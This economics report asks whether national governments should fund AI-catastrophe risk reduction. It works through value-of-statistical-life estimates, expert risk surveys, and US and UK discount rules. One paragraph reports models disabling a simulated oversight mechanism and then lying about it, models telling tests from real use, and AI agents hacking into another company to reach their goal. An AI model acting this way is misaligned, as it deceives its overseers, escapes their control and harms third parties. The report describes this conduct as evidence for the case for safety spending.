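# The national-interest case for government spending on AI risk

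## The question and the ideas it rests on

The question in this report is whether government spending to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe is worth its cost when the government counts only the benefits to its own population. An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, misused or out of human control, kill a large share of humanity or permanently disempower it. Governments can make such an event less likely or less harmful by paying for research, testing, oversight and defences. Most of the people this safety spending protects live abroad and pay no tax to the government that funds it, so the national-interest case excludes the benefits to them.

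Suppose, for illustration, that the government of a country of 50 million people can spend $1 billion on a programme that lowers the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 for each of the 8.3 billion people on Earth. On average, the programme saves 83,000 lives, 500 of them in that country. An official who applies national standing, the rule that only benefits and costs to a country's own population count, counts only those 500. Lawyers and economists dispute the rule, but it is a demanding test, because a programme that is worth funding for its benefits to the country's own population is also worth funding when everyone is counted, as long as it does no harm abroad.

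Two more familiar arguments for the same spending do not accept this restriction. Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, hold that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, see two difficulties in basing government policy on this view. Many people reject it, and anyone who accepts it would have to support extreme sacrifices now, such as building sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would not accept such sacrifices. The other argument counts everyone now alive, wherever they live, which gives the full 83,000 in the example. It has wide moral appeal, but it will not persuade a finance ministry that recognises no duty to foreigners. The national-interest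 argument needs neither premise, but it excludes more than 99% of the benefit from the calculation.

### Public goods and free-riding

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. A good is excludable when its owner can keep out people who do not pay. A cinema can turn away people without tickets, so a film screening is excludable, but it is not rival because one viewer's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give examples on the scale of countries in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A cross-border oil reserve is both rival and excludable. Ocean fish stocks are rival, but it is hard to keep others from fishing them. A satellite network can serve one more user at no loss to the rest and still shut out those who have not paid.

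A public good is neither rival nor excludable. It is global when no country can exclude another from it and one country's use does not leave less for others. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples.

A lower probability of AI catastrophe seems to belong on that list. The government in the example cannot make its own 50 million people safer from a worldwide disaster without making the neighbours safer too, and its citizens lose nothing when the neighbours are safer. Blomquist and colleagues add that the knowledge behind safety measures tends to spread, because researchers in the field have usually published their papers and code openly. In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice declared that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public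 good", in a statement that Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

Lower AI risk fits the definition of a public good better than the means of achieving it do. Computing power and specialist staff are rival and excludable. A state can keep a testing tool secret, and some research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them better products or better weapons. A government may therefore keep some of the benefits of its spending for itself, which gives it a reason to pay that the theory of public goods leaves out.

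A country free-rides when it enjoys a benefit that others pay for and pays less than it would if acting alone. Suppose a larger neighbour has already funded the $1 billion programme. The country of 50 million then has its 500 lives saved without spending anything, which gives it a strong reason to keep its money. If many governments reason this way, total spending falls below the level that would be best for all of them together. A country so small that the programme would cost more than its own citizens gain is not free-riding in this sense, because it would not have paid even if nobody else could, although the world ends up with too little protection in either case.

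### Putting a price on a small risk

To compare 500 lives with $1 billion, an official needs a money value for reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is $10 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life, and no one in the group would accept certain death for that sum. As Shulman and Thornley explain, researchers estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

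The method carries over fairly easily to catastrophes. The deaths would come all at once, but the programme offers each citizen today a small cut in personal risk, which is what VSL measures. Because the method counts only deaths, it leaves out the harm of a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. It may also understate the loss of a whole society, which may be worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

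With a VSL of $10 million, the 500 lives in the example are worth $5 billion. The benefit-cost ratio, the money value of a policy's benefits divided by its cost, is therefore 5, and a policy passes the test when the ratio is at least one. In general:

benefit-cost ratio = (risk reduction × population × VSL) ÷ cost

Real appraisals also apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage that marks down benefits which arrive later. The example ignores it.

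The weak point in the formula is the risk reduction. Nobody can measure how far a programme lowers the probability of something that has never happened. An official can, however, set the ratio to one and solve for the missing number:

break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ (population × VSL)

For the country in the example, this is $1 billion ÷ (50 million × $10 million), or 1 in 500,000. The official then only needs to know whether the programme plausibly achieves at least that much. The formula gives the fall in each citizen's risk of dying, so if the catastrophe would kill only half the population, its probability has to fall by twice as much. For the same cost and value per life, the required fall in risk is smaller in a country with more people.

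| Whose lives count | Lives saved on average | Value | Benefit-cost ratio | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country of 5 million | 50 | $0.5 billion | 0.5 | 1 in 50,000 |
| A country of 50 million | 500 | $5 billion | 5 | 1 in 500,000 |
| A country of 330 million, roughly the United States | 3,300 | $33 billion | 33 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Everyone alive | 83,000 | $830 billion | 830 | 1 in 83 million |

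The last row values every life at $10 million. That is too high as a measure of what people would actually pay, since people in poorer countries can afford to spend less on safety.

### What the money buys and how large the risk is

Safety spending covers several kinds of work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for dangerous abilities, incident reporting, technical safeguards inside AI systems, and research into how those systems work and how to keep them under human control. Because these measures will sometimes fail, the report also includes "societal resilience", such as stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to a new kind of threat.

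Their reasons for concern come partly from misuse. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Other evidence concerns control. In one laboratory experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about having done so. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not permanently escape human control. In the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The break-in was far from a catastrophe,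 but the agents committed it in pursuit of a goal that people had set them.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues find human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The most quoted numbers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarises the 1,321 answers to one version, which asked about extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment and set no date. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%,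 and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also notes that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, differ from specialists in the field by a factor of about ten. A later survey, from December 2024, produced a median of 10%, with a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above, as reported by Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

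Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the questions in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings gave medians of about 5%, with one at 10%, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. That is a fair answer on wording and dropouts, but it cannot show what researchers who never began the survey would have said. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential danger is not their main worry. Both findings can be true, because a researcher may worry most about harms that are already happening and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

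Estimates for nearer dates and smaller disasters are high. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophic outcome, for example a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, was far lower than the one used above to define an AI catastrophe. Assuming practical countermeasures were in place, the experts put five risks above 10%, which suggests that they expect safety work to help.

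The L.A. Times reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, called 10% not unreasonable but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has put the chance at about 50%, without giving a date. Sceptics doubt that such numbers mean anything. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University says it is hard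 in practice to make a working virus from a design. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) nonetheless reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

In the cost-benefit test, the total risk matters mainly because it limits how much risk a programme can remove. If citizens face a 5% risk, the $1 billion programme breaks even by removing one part in 25,000 of it. If the risk is 0.5%, the programme has to remove one part in 2,500. Both reductions look modest, so a government can leave much of the disagreement between 0.5% and 5% unsettled. It cannot ignore the view that the risk is practically zero, because if the risk is below 1 in 500,000, even a programme that removed all of it would fail the test. The date of a catastrophe also matters, since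 few of today's citizens would be alive in 2090, but most of the survey figures don't specify a date.

### Spending something and spending enough

A state can have reason to fund a public good on its own, even if it would not spend enough for the world. People often confuse these two issues, and some wrongly conclude from the term "public good" that no state will pay. The country of 50 million gains $5 billion from a $1 billion programme even if every other government does nothing. Blomquist and colleagues recall that the economist Mancur Olson called actors in this position a "privileged group", because they have enough resources and enough to gain that they provide the good whatever others do.

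Countries still have reason to cooperate even when a programme's national benefits comfortably exceed its cost. Suppose that after the first programme the same government could cut the risk by a further 1 in 100,000, this time for $10 billion. Its citizens would again gain $5 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government would stop. Yet the second programme would still be worth many times its price to the world as a whole. Shulman and Thornley describe a larger example, a $1 trillion measure that is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions but worthwhile for a coalition that shares the bill.

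A small country may find a programme worth funding only if others share the cost. A country of 5 million people would gain $500 million from the original $1 billion programme, so it is right not to fund it alone. If ten such countries split the cost, each would pay $100 million for the same $500 million benefit. But each would do even better if the other nine paid for it.

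## Cost-benefit calculations for the United States

Two published calculations apply the cost-benefit test to the United States. Shulman and Thornley ask whether Americans would gain more than they pay from a fixed package of measures against several threats, costing at most $400 billion over ten years. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of national income Americans should give up each year to lower the risk from AI alone. His estimates average about 8% of GDP, or roughly $2.5 trillion a year.

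### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American then has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

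They assume that the package lowers the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, roughly one-eighteenth of the total. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills 5 billion is at least 5/9. The rest is multiplication:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
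| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the risk fell at once | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years of discounting at 7% | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Benefit-cost ratio | $646 billion ÷ $400 billion | 1.6 |

Most of these inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the package. The $7 million is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for the VSL, and 7% is a high discount rate. The calculation also puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. The $400 billion cost is also higher than the itemised costs, which add up to $319.6 billion.

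Some of the benefit goes to Americans not yet born. Using population projections, Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. That 80% is worth $517 billion, so the package's benefits exceed its costs even if the government ignores the benefits to people born later.

In their central case, the ratio of benefits to costs is over 20. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than 0.1, and they replace the cautious inputs with a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%. These changes raise the benefit to $8.05 trillion. The larger risk reduction multiplies the benefit by five, while the higher VSL and lower discount rate together multiply it by about two and a half. The increase in the ratio from 1.6 to over 20 therefore depends most on a judgement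 about how well the package works.

Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life, which narrows the margin. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley find that the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, it would be worth half that and the package would fail the cost-benefit test, although they believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

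The itemised bill shows how little of this concerns AI. It consists of:

- $176.4 billion for biological defence, which is the Biden administration's five-year request of $88.2 billion doubled to cover ten years;
- $122.4 billion for a network that monitors American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens;
- $0.8 billion for the Biological Weapons Convention;
- up to $10 billion for measures against nuclear war;
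- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

About 3% of the money goes to AI. The $646 billion total covers the whole package, so it doesn't show whether AI spending is worthwhile by itself. The package could pass a cost-benefit test because the pandemic measures work, even if the AI research achieves nothing, or because the AI research is cost-effective enough to make up for waste elsewhere.

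The pandemic measures can also be justified from the historical record, without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size have struck about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures cost. There is no comparable record of AI disasters from which to estimate the value of preventing one.

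### What $10 billion for AI has to achieve

The AI money can still face the test alone. If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion pays for itself when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. The simple break-even formula gives 1 in 231,000 with the same $7 million per life. The requirement here is stricter because four people in nine survive the catastrophe and because the benefit arrives ten years after the money. Other valuations move the figure by a factor of about four:

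| Valuation | Worth of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even cut for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discount rate | $412 billion | 1 in 41,000 |
| $7 million per life, 7%, only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1 in 52,000 |
| $7 million per life, 7%, all Americans | $646 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| $11.8 million per life, 3%, all Americans | $1.61 trillion | 1 in 161,000 |

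How demanding a 1 in 65,000 reduction is depends on the size of the risk. Ord's 10% for the century comes to about 1% per decade at a constant rate. At that level, the programme would need about a 1 in 650 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen this decade. If the risk is 0.1% per decade, the required chance is 1 in 65. If it is 0.01%, the required chance is about 15%, which is a lot to expect from any research budget.

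The case for the first $10 billion is stronger because current spending is low. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, so $1 billion a year would multiply it at least tenfold, and they expect that much easy and useful work remains undone. They also warn that returns fall steeply as spending grows, because measures overlap. In their biology example, safer research practices and an early-warning network would each halve a 1% risk, but once one has cut it to 0.5%, the other removes only a further 0.25 percentage points. Two AI safeguards that catch the same failures would overlap in the same way. A good result for the first $10 billion is therefore only weak evidence that the next $100 billion would be worth spending.

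### How much of national income to spend

Jones uses the US response to COVID-19 as a benchmark, without claiming that it was the right size. In 2020, Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least that large, he reasons, a comparable sacrifice may be worthwhile. He also makes a calculation from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over ten to twenty years, that suggests spending 5% to 10% of income a year, before adjusting for how much of the risk the money can remove.

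The model makes that adjustment. A representative person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. A single moment of danger comes at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. If people survive it, they enjoy the rest of their lives. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*, V is the well-being of the remaining years of life, and β discounts it because it comes later. More spending reduces consumption now but raises the chance of collecting V. At the best level of spending the two effects balance exactly:

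u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

At the optimal level of spending, the well-being that people lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the well-being they gain because that dollar lowers the risk. Economists call this the first-order condition. Jones rearranges it so that the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With what he regards as low values (0.01, 1% and 180), the ratio is 1.8%.

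To solve the model fully he needs a formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending. Spending can remove only a share φ of it, however large the budget, so the risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀. N is the number of people who each spend *x*, and α sets how quickly spending shrinks the removable part. Because α has no obvious meaning, Jones sets it using a quantity that is easier to interpret, the fraction ξ of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on reducing it for one year.

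In the baseline the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. A year of total national effort therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The VSL is $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, the annual discount factor is 0.99, and people born in the future count for nothing. The solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

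| Assumption | Best yearly spending, % of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

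Because he doesn't know the right values, he also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk varied evenly between 0% and 2%, the removable share between 0% and 100%, ξ between 0 and 0.99, and the VSL between $5 million and $15 million. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs at zero fell to 12.8%.

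Press coverage has sometimes made the result sound more uniform than it is. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in almost every scenario. That is true of the table above, where every figure exceeds 5%, but not of the simulations, where no spending was justified in a third of the runs.

The best choice is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. With some rounding, Jones gives the condition as

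ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where T is the number of years before the danger arrives and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If money were five times less effective, or the removable share five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. A risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would give 0.3, with the same conclusion. A small danger and a hopeless one thus lead to the same budget.

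### A problem with the baseline result

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the model's other numbers. A willingness to pay of 0.6 means that removing all of the removable risk, half a percentage point, is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Jones's August 2025 slides confirm that spending a full year's GDP removes half of that risk, so the country would pay 100% of a year's GDP for a benefit worth about 30%. The recommended plan spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, to remove a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP.

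The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures income in units of ten-year GDP when he works out what spending achieves, but in units of one year's consumption when he values a remaining life at 180. As a result, ten years of payments are counted as one. If the payments are counted in full, T drops out of the condition above, and the baseline product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With those inputs, the best choice is to spend nothing, and far more than a third of the simulations would give the same result.

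Large spending could still be justified. With the other baseline values unchanged and the payments counted in full, the first dollar pays for itself once the ten-year risk passes about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5%, but those estimates have no time limit, so they don't establish a 5% risk within ten years.

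Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at a conference. His slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, give a smaller version of the rough three-number calculation in dollars. They multiply $100,000 by 0.01 to get $1,000 per person, with two question marks over the step that assumes the 0.01. If the $1,000 covers ten years, it comes to about $34 billion a year for the country, or around a tenth of 1% of GDP. That is still hundreds of times worldwide spending on existential AI risk in 2024, which DT Next puts at a little over $100 million.

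### How much risk a dollar removes

Every figure so far depends on the effect of the spending, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds that match everything known about ours but differ in everything uncertain, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more room than a chapter allows. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but gives readers who doubt the measures no new reason to think they would work.

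Jones handles the same ignorance more candidly by using wide ranges, but they are not based on data about safety research. Drawing ξ evenly between 0 and 0.99 assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove, on average, about half of the removable risk. With a range from 0 to 0.1, the same model would give much lower spending.

The two calculations also disagree sharply about how much a given sum lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, and probably by 0.5. Under the baseline assumptions in Jones's model, the same sum lowers it by only about 0.0045 points, which is 20 to 110 times less. The package covers three threats and the model covers only one, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Under the same baseline assumptions, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by roughly 1 in 900,000, far less than the 1 in 65,000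 needed to break even on the cautious valuation.

This result comes partly from the shape of the risk formula, which treats the first billion dollars as about as effective as the hundredth. The size of the effect depends on a guess about what spending $31 trillion, a year's GDP, would do. If a few urgent projects provide most of the achievable benefit, a modest programme could be excellent value even though spending $31 trillion would be absurd. The guess is therefore a poor guide to a programme of $1 billion a year.

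Within days of seeing the paper's conclusions, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, asked how effective the spending would be. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised the conclusions in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) and argued that the United States alone should spend thousands of times more than the world does now. A commenter on the post, who had not read the paper, asked what it assumed about risk reduction per dollar and feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, since people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger. In the formula for δ(x), more money can never raise the risk, but in practice it could, because research meant to make models more reliable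 can also make them more capable.

Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be treated as a separate item, because many proposed measures would also change how fast companies develop AI. Their cost therefore includes products and growth that are delayed or lost. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow the technology dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is worth too much. If he is right about the method, funding research would not address the risk, and the comparison with COVID-19, where the cost was lost economic activity, fits better than its critics allow. But his claim is too sweeping. Shulman and Thornley propose research into making AI systems do what people intend and into understanding how neural networks behave, and governments can fund both without stopping development.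 This research is an alternative to a slowdown, though it is not known whether it would lower the risk enough.

Jones concedes much of this. In his slides from August 2025, he calls the argument from the VSL "incomplete so far" until it accounts for how effective mitigation is, and he ends by asking which strategies would work. He also ends with a smaller figure than the paper's averages, saying it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he could not give the exact number, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The published version of his chapter, in the 2025 volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, keeps the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios.

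His reply is adequate support for spending more, but weak support for a particular amount. An official defending a rise from $100 million to $1 billion a year needs only the 1 in 65,000 figure, and can cut the programme later if it achieves little. Defending 1% of GDP requires far more, because ten years at that rate cost about $3.1 trillion. On the cautious valuation, with the money paid at the start, the spending would have to reduce risk by about 0.5 percentage points, nearly half of the 1% per decade implied by Ord's estimate.

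Lashkari also asks whether a government that cannot trust any single probability should prepare for the worst plausible one. That rule favours spending if the worst case is a high risk that spending can reduce, but favours spending nothing if it is a high risk that spending cannot reduce, so the government still needs to know what works. In his slides, he adds that the model also leaves out catastrophes that kill no one, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of economic and political power. Counting them would raise the estimated benefits of any programme that also prevents them.

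### What Americans have paid to avert extinction

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses spending on asteroid defence to test whether the VSL describes what Americans actually pay to avoid extinction. She puts the American cost over ten years at $3 billion, a generous estimate, and guesses that the effort halved the risk. On her figures, the probability that an asteroid wipes out the US population within ten years fell by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, the spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for lives ten years from now.

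The estimate is rough, as she acknowledges. It treats any asteroid large enough to destroy a city as if it would kill the whole population if it struck the United States. Counting only the larger asteroids that threaten civilisation raises the implied value of a life to about $1.2 million, which is still very low. At $0.75 million per life instead of $7 million, $10 billion of AI spending breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 7,000, which is about 1.4% of the total risk if the ten-year risk is 1%.

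Low spending does not prove that Americans place a low value on survival. Chevalier suggests that voters may instead find small probabilities hard to judge, and notes that only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not monitor asteroids that might hit the Earth. She accepts that Jones's model may be right about what the country should spend if extinction is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Her asteroid figures are better evidence about what Congress will pay, and they suggest that officials who cite a ratio of 20 in budget discussions should not expect to get the funding they request.

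Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, 1/2,000 of the VSL. Impatient_Longtermist replied that the paper counts only American lives because government appraisals do. For a government that applies national standing, this settles the matter, since those charities save foreign lives. The proper comparison is with other ways of saving Americans. On the cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved before discounting, and Shulman and Thornley argue that many transport and environmental rules cost more per life saved.

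### The United States as the only payer

Both calculations treat the country as a single buyer. Shulman and Thornley charge the whole package to the United States, but mention that other governments might share the cost, which would improve the ratio for Americans. Jones does not name a payer, and his representative person could stand for a country or for the world. The choice matters because the risk in his formula depends only on total spending. If ξ describes what a year of the whole world's income would achieve, Americans acting alone would achieve much less than the model implies. Chevalier, in a comment published in the same volume as Jones's chapter, suggests that the natural reading is for every national government to contribute in proportion to its GDP.

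Assuming that only the United States pays is reasonable as a first test of the national interest, but it leaves out how others respond. Suppose that for every dollar the United States adds, foreign governments and AI companies spend 50 cents less on safety. A $10 billion programme then adds only $5 billion to global safety spending, and each of those added dollars has to remove twice as much risk for the programme to break even.

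Chevalier adds that the usual VSL comes from purchases whose benefits the buyer can keep. A government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, and people who stay at home during an epidemic protect themselves more than others. Protection against extinction benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. This difference doesn't change the value of each American life saved, but it makes the response to COVID-19 a weaker guide to what a government will do when foreigners receive the same protection free.

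She expects the problem to be worst when the safety measure is a limit on AI development. Other countries can benefit from American research on AI safety, but if the United States limits what its own companies may build, poorer countries with more to gain from immediate growth may push ahead and raise the risk again. Jones describes the same incentive among AI companies, each of which reasons that slowing down alone would not stop the others. He points to international agreements like those on nuclear weapons as a possible solution.

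## Official rules on discounting and on whose lives count

Officials who appraise safety spending must follow published government rules on discount rates and on whether foreign lives count. Since the start of 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom have changed their discounting rules in opposite directions.

### Discount rates in the United States

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on the economic analysis of regulations. Under the 2003 version, they use discount rates of 3% and 7%, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. The 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment, on the reasoning that a public project may take money from investments that would have earned that much. The 3% rate is based on the return on government bonds and represents the rate at which ordinary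 savers trade consumption now for consumption later.

In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% discount rates with a default of 2%. OMB's draft had proposed 1.7%, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the new circular and bring back the 2003 version, so agencies are again using 3% and 7%. OMB's regulatory office, OIRA, uses the 7% rate for its accounting under that order. In its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a continuing cost of $200 million that begins in 2026 appears as $175 million in 2024 terms.

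A-4 covers regulations. Spending programmes, which include most of what this report calls safety spending, fall under a separate OMB circular, A-94, whose 1992 text set a base rate of 7% for public investment. OMB also issues a table of much lower rates under A-94 every year. These yearly rates apply to leases and to comparisons to find the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal, and analysts may not use them to weigh the costs and benefits of public investment (OMB 2026). Congress can fund a research programme without seeing any cost-benefit analysis.

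### How the British rate is built

The British government's manual for appraising public projects is the Green Book. Until 2003 its discount rate followed the same reasoning as the American 7%, the return that money would earn in the private sector. HM Treasury then switched to a rate that represents how society values benefits at different dates. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance issued in February, builds it from four numbers:

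r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

The first term, δ, measures impatience, the preference for having a benefit sooner. L is an allowance for catastrophe. The last term reflects rising incomes. HM Treasury expects consumption per person to grow by 2% a year (*g*), and assumes that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich (a μ of 1). Benefits to people in the future, who are expected to be richer, therefore count for less.

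All four numbers are uncertain. The estimates HM Treasury cites run from 0% to 1% for δ and from 1.0 to 1.5 for μ. If μ were 1.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, the rate would be 4.5%. Because these uncertainties grow with time, the guidance lowers the rate to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75.

HM Treasury discounts benefits to health and life at a separate rate of 1.5%. It drops the income term for them because a year of life does not become less valuable to people as they grow richer. Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is lives saved, so under the February guidance an appraisal of AI safety would discount most of its benefits at 1.5%, less than a quarter of the higher American rate.

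Other governments' discount rates differ just as widely. Australia's guidance for regulatory analysis has long used 7%, with sensitivity checks at 3% and 10%. In 2024, New Zealand's Treasury adopted 2% for the first 30 years of non-commercial proposals.

### What the rate does to a benefit of 100

The value today of a benefit worth 100 in year *t* is 100 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ. Holding each rate constant gives these results:

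| Rate | Where governments have used it | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | United States, higher rate; Australia | 71 | 51 | 13 |
| 3.5% | United Kingdom, standard rate until October 2026 | 84 | 71 | 36 |
| 3% | United States, lower rate; United Kingdom, new standard rate | 86 | 74 | 41 |
| 2% | United States, 2023 text; New Zealand | 91 | 82 | 55 |
| 1.5% | United Kingdom, health and life, February 2026 guidance | 93 | 86 | 64 |

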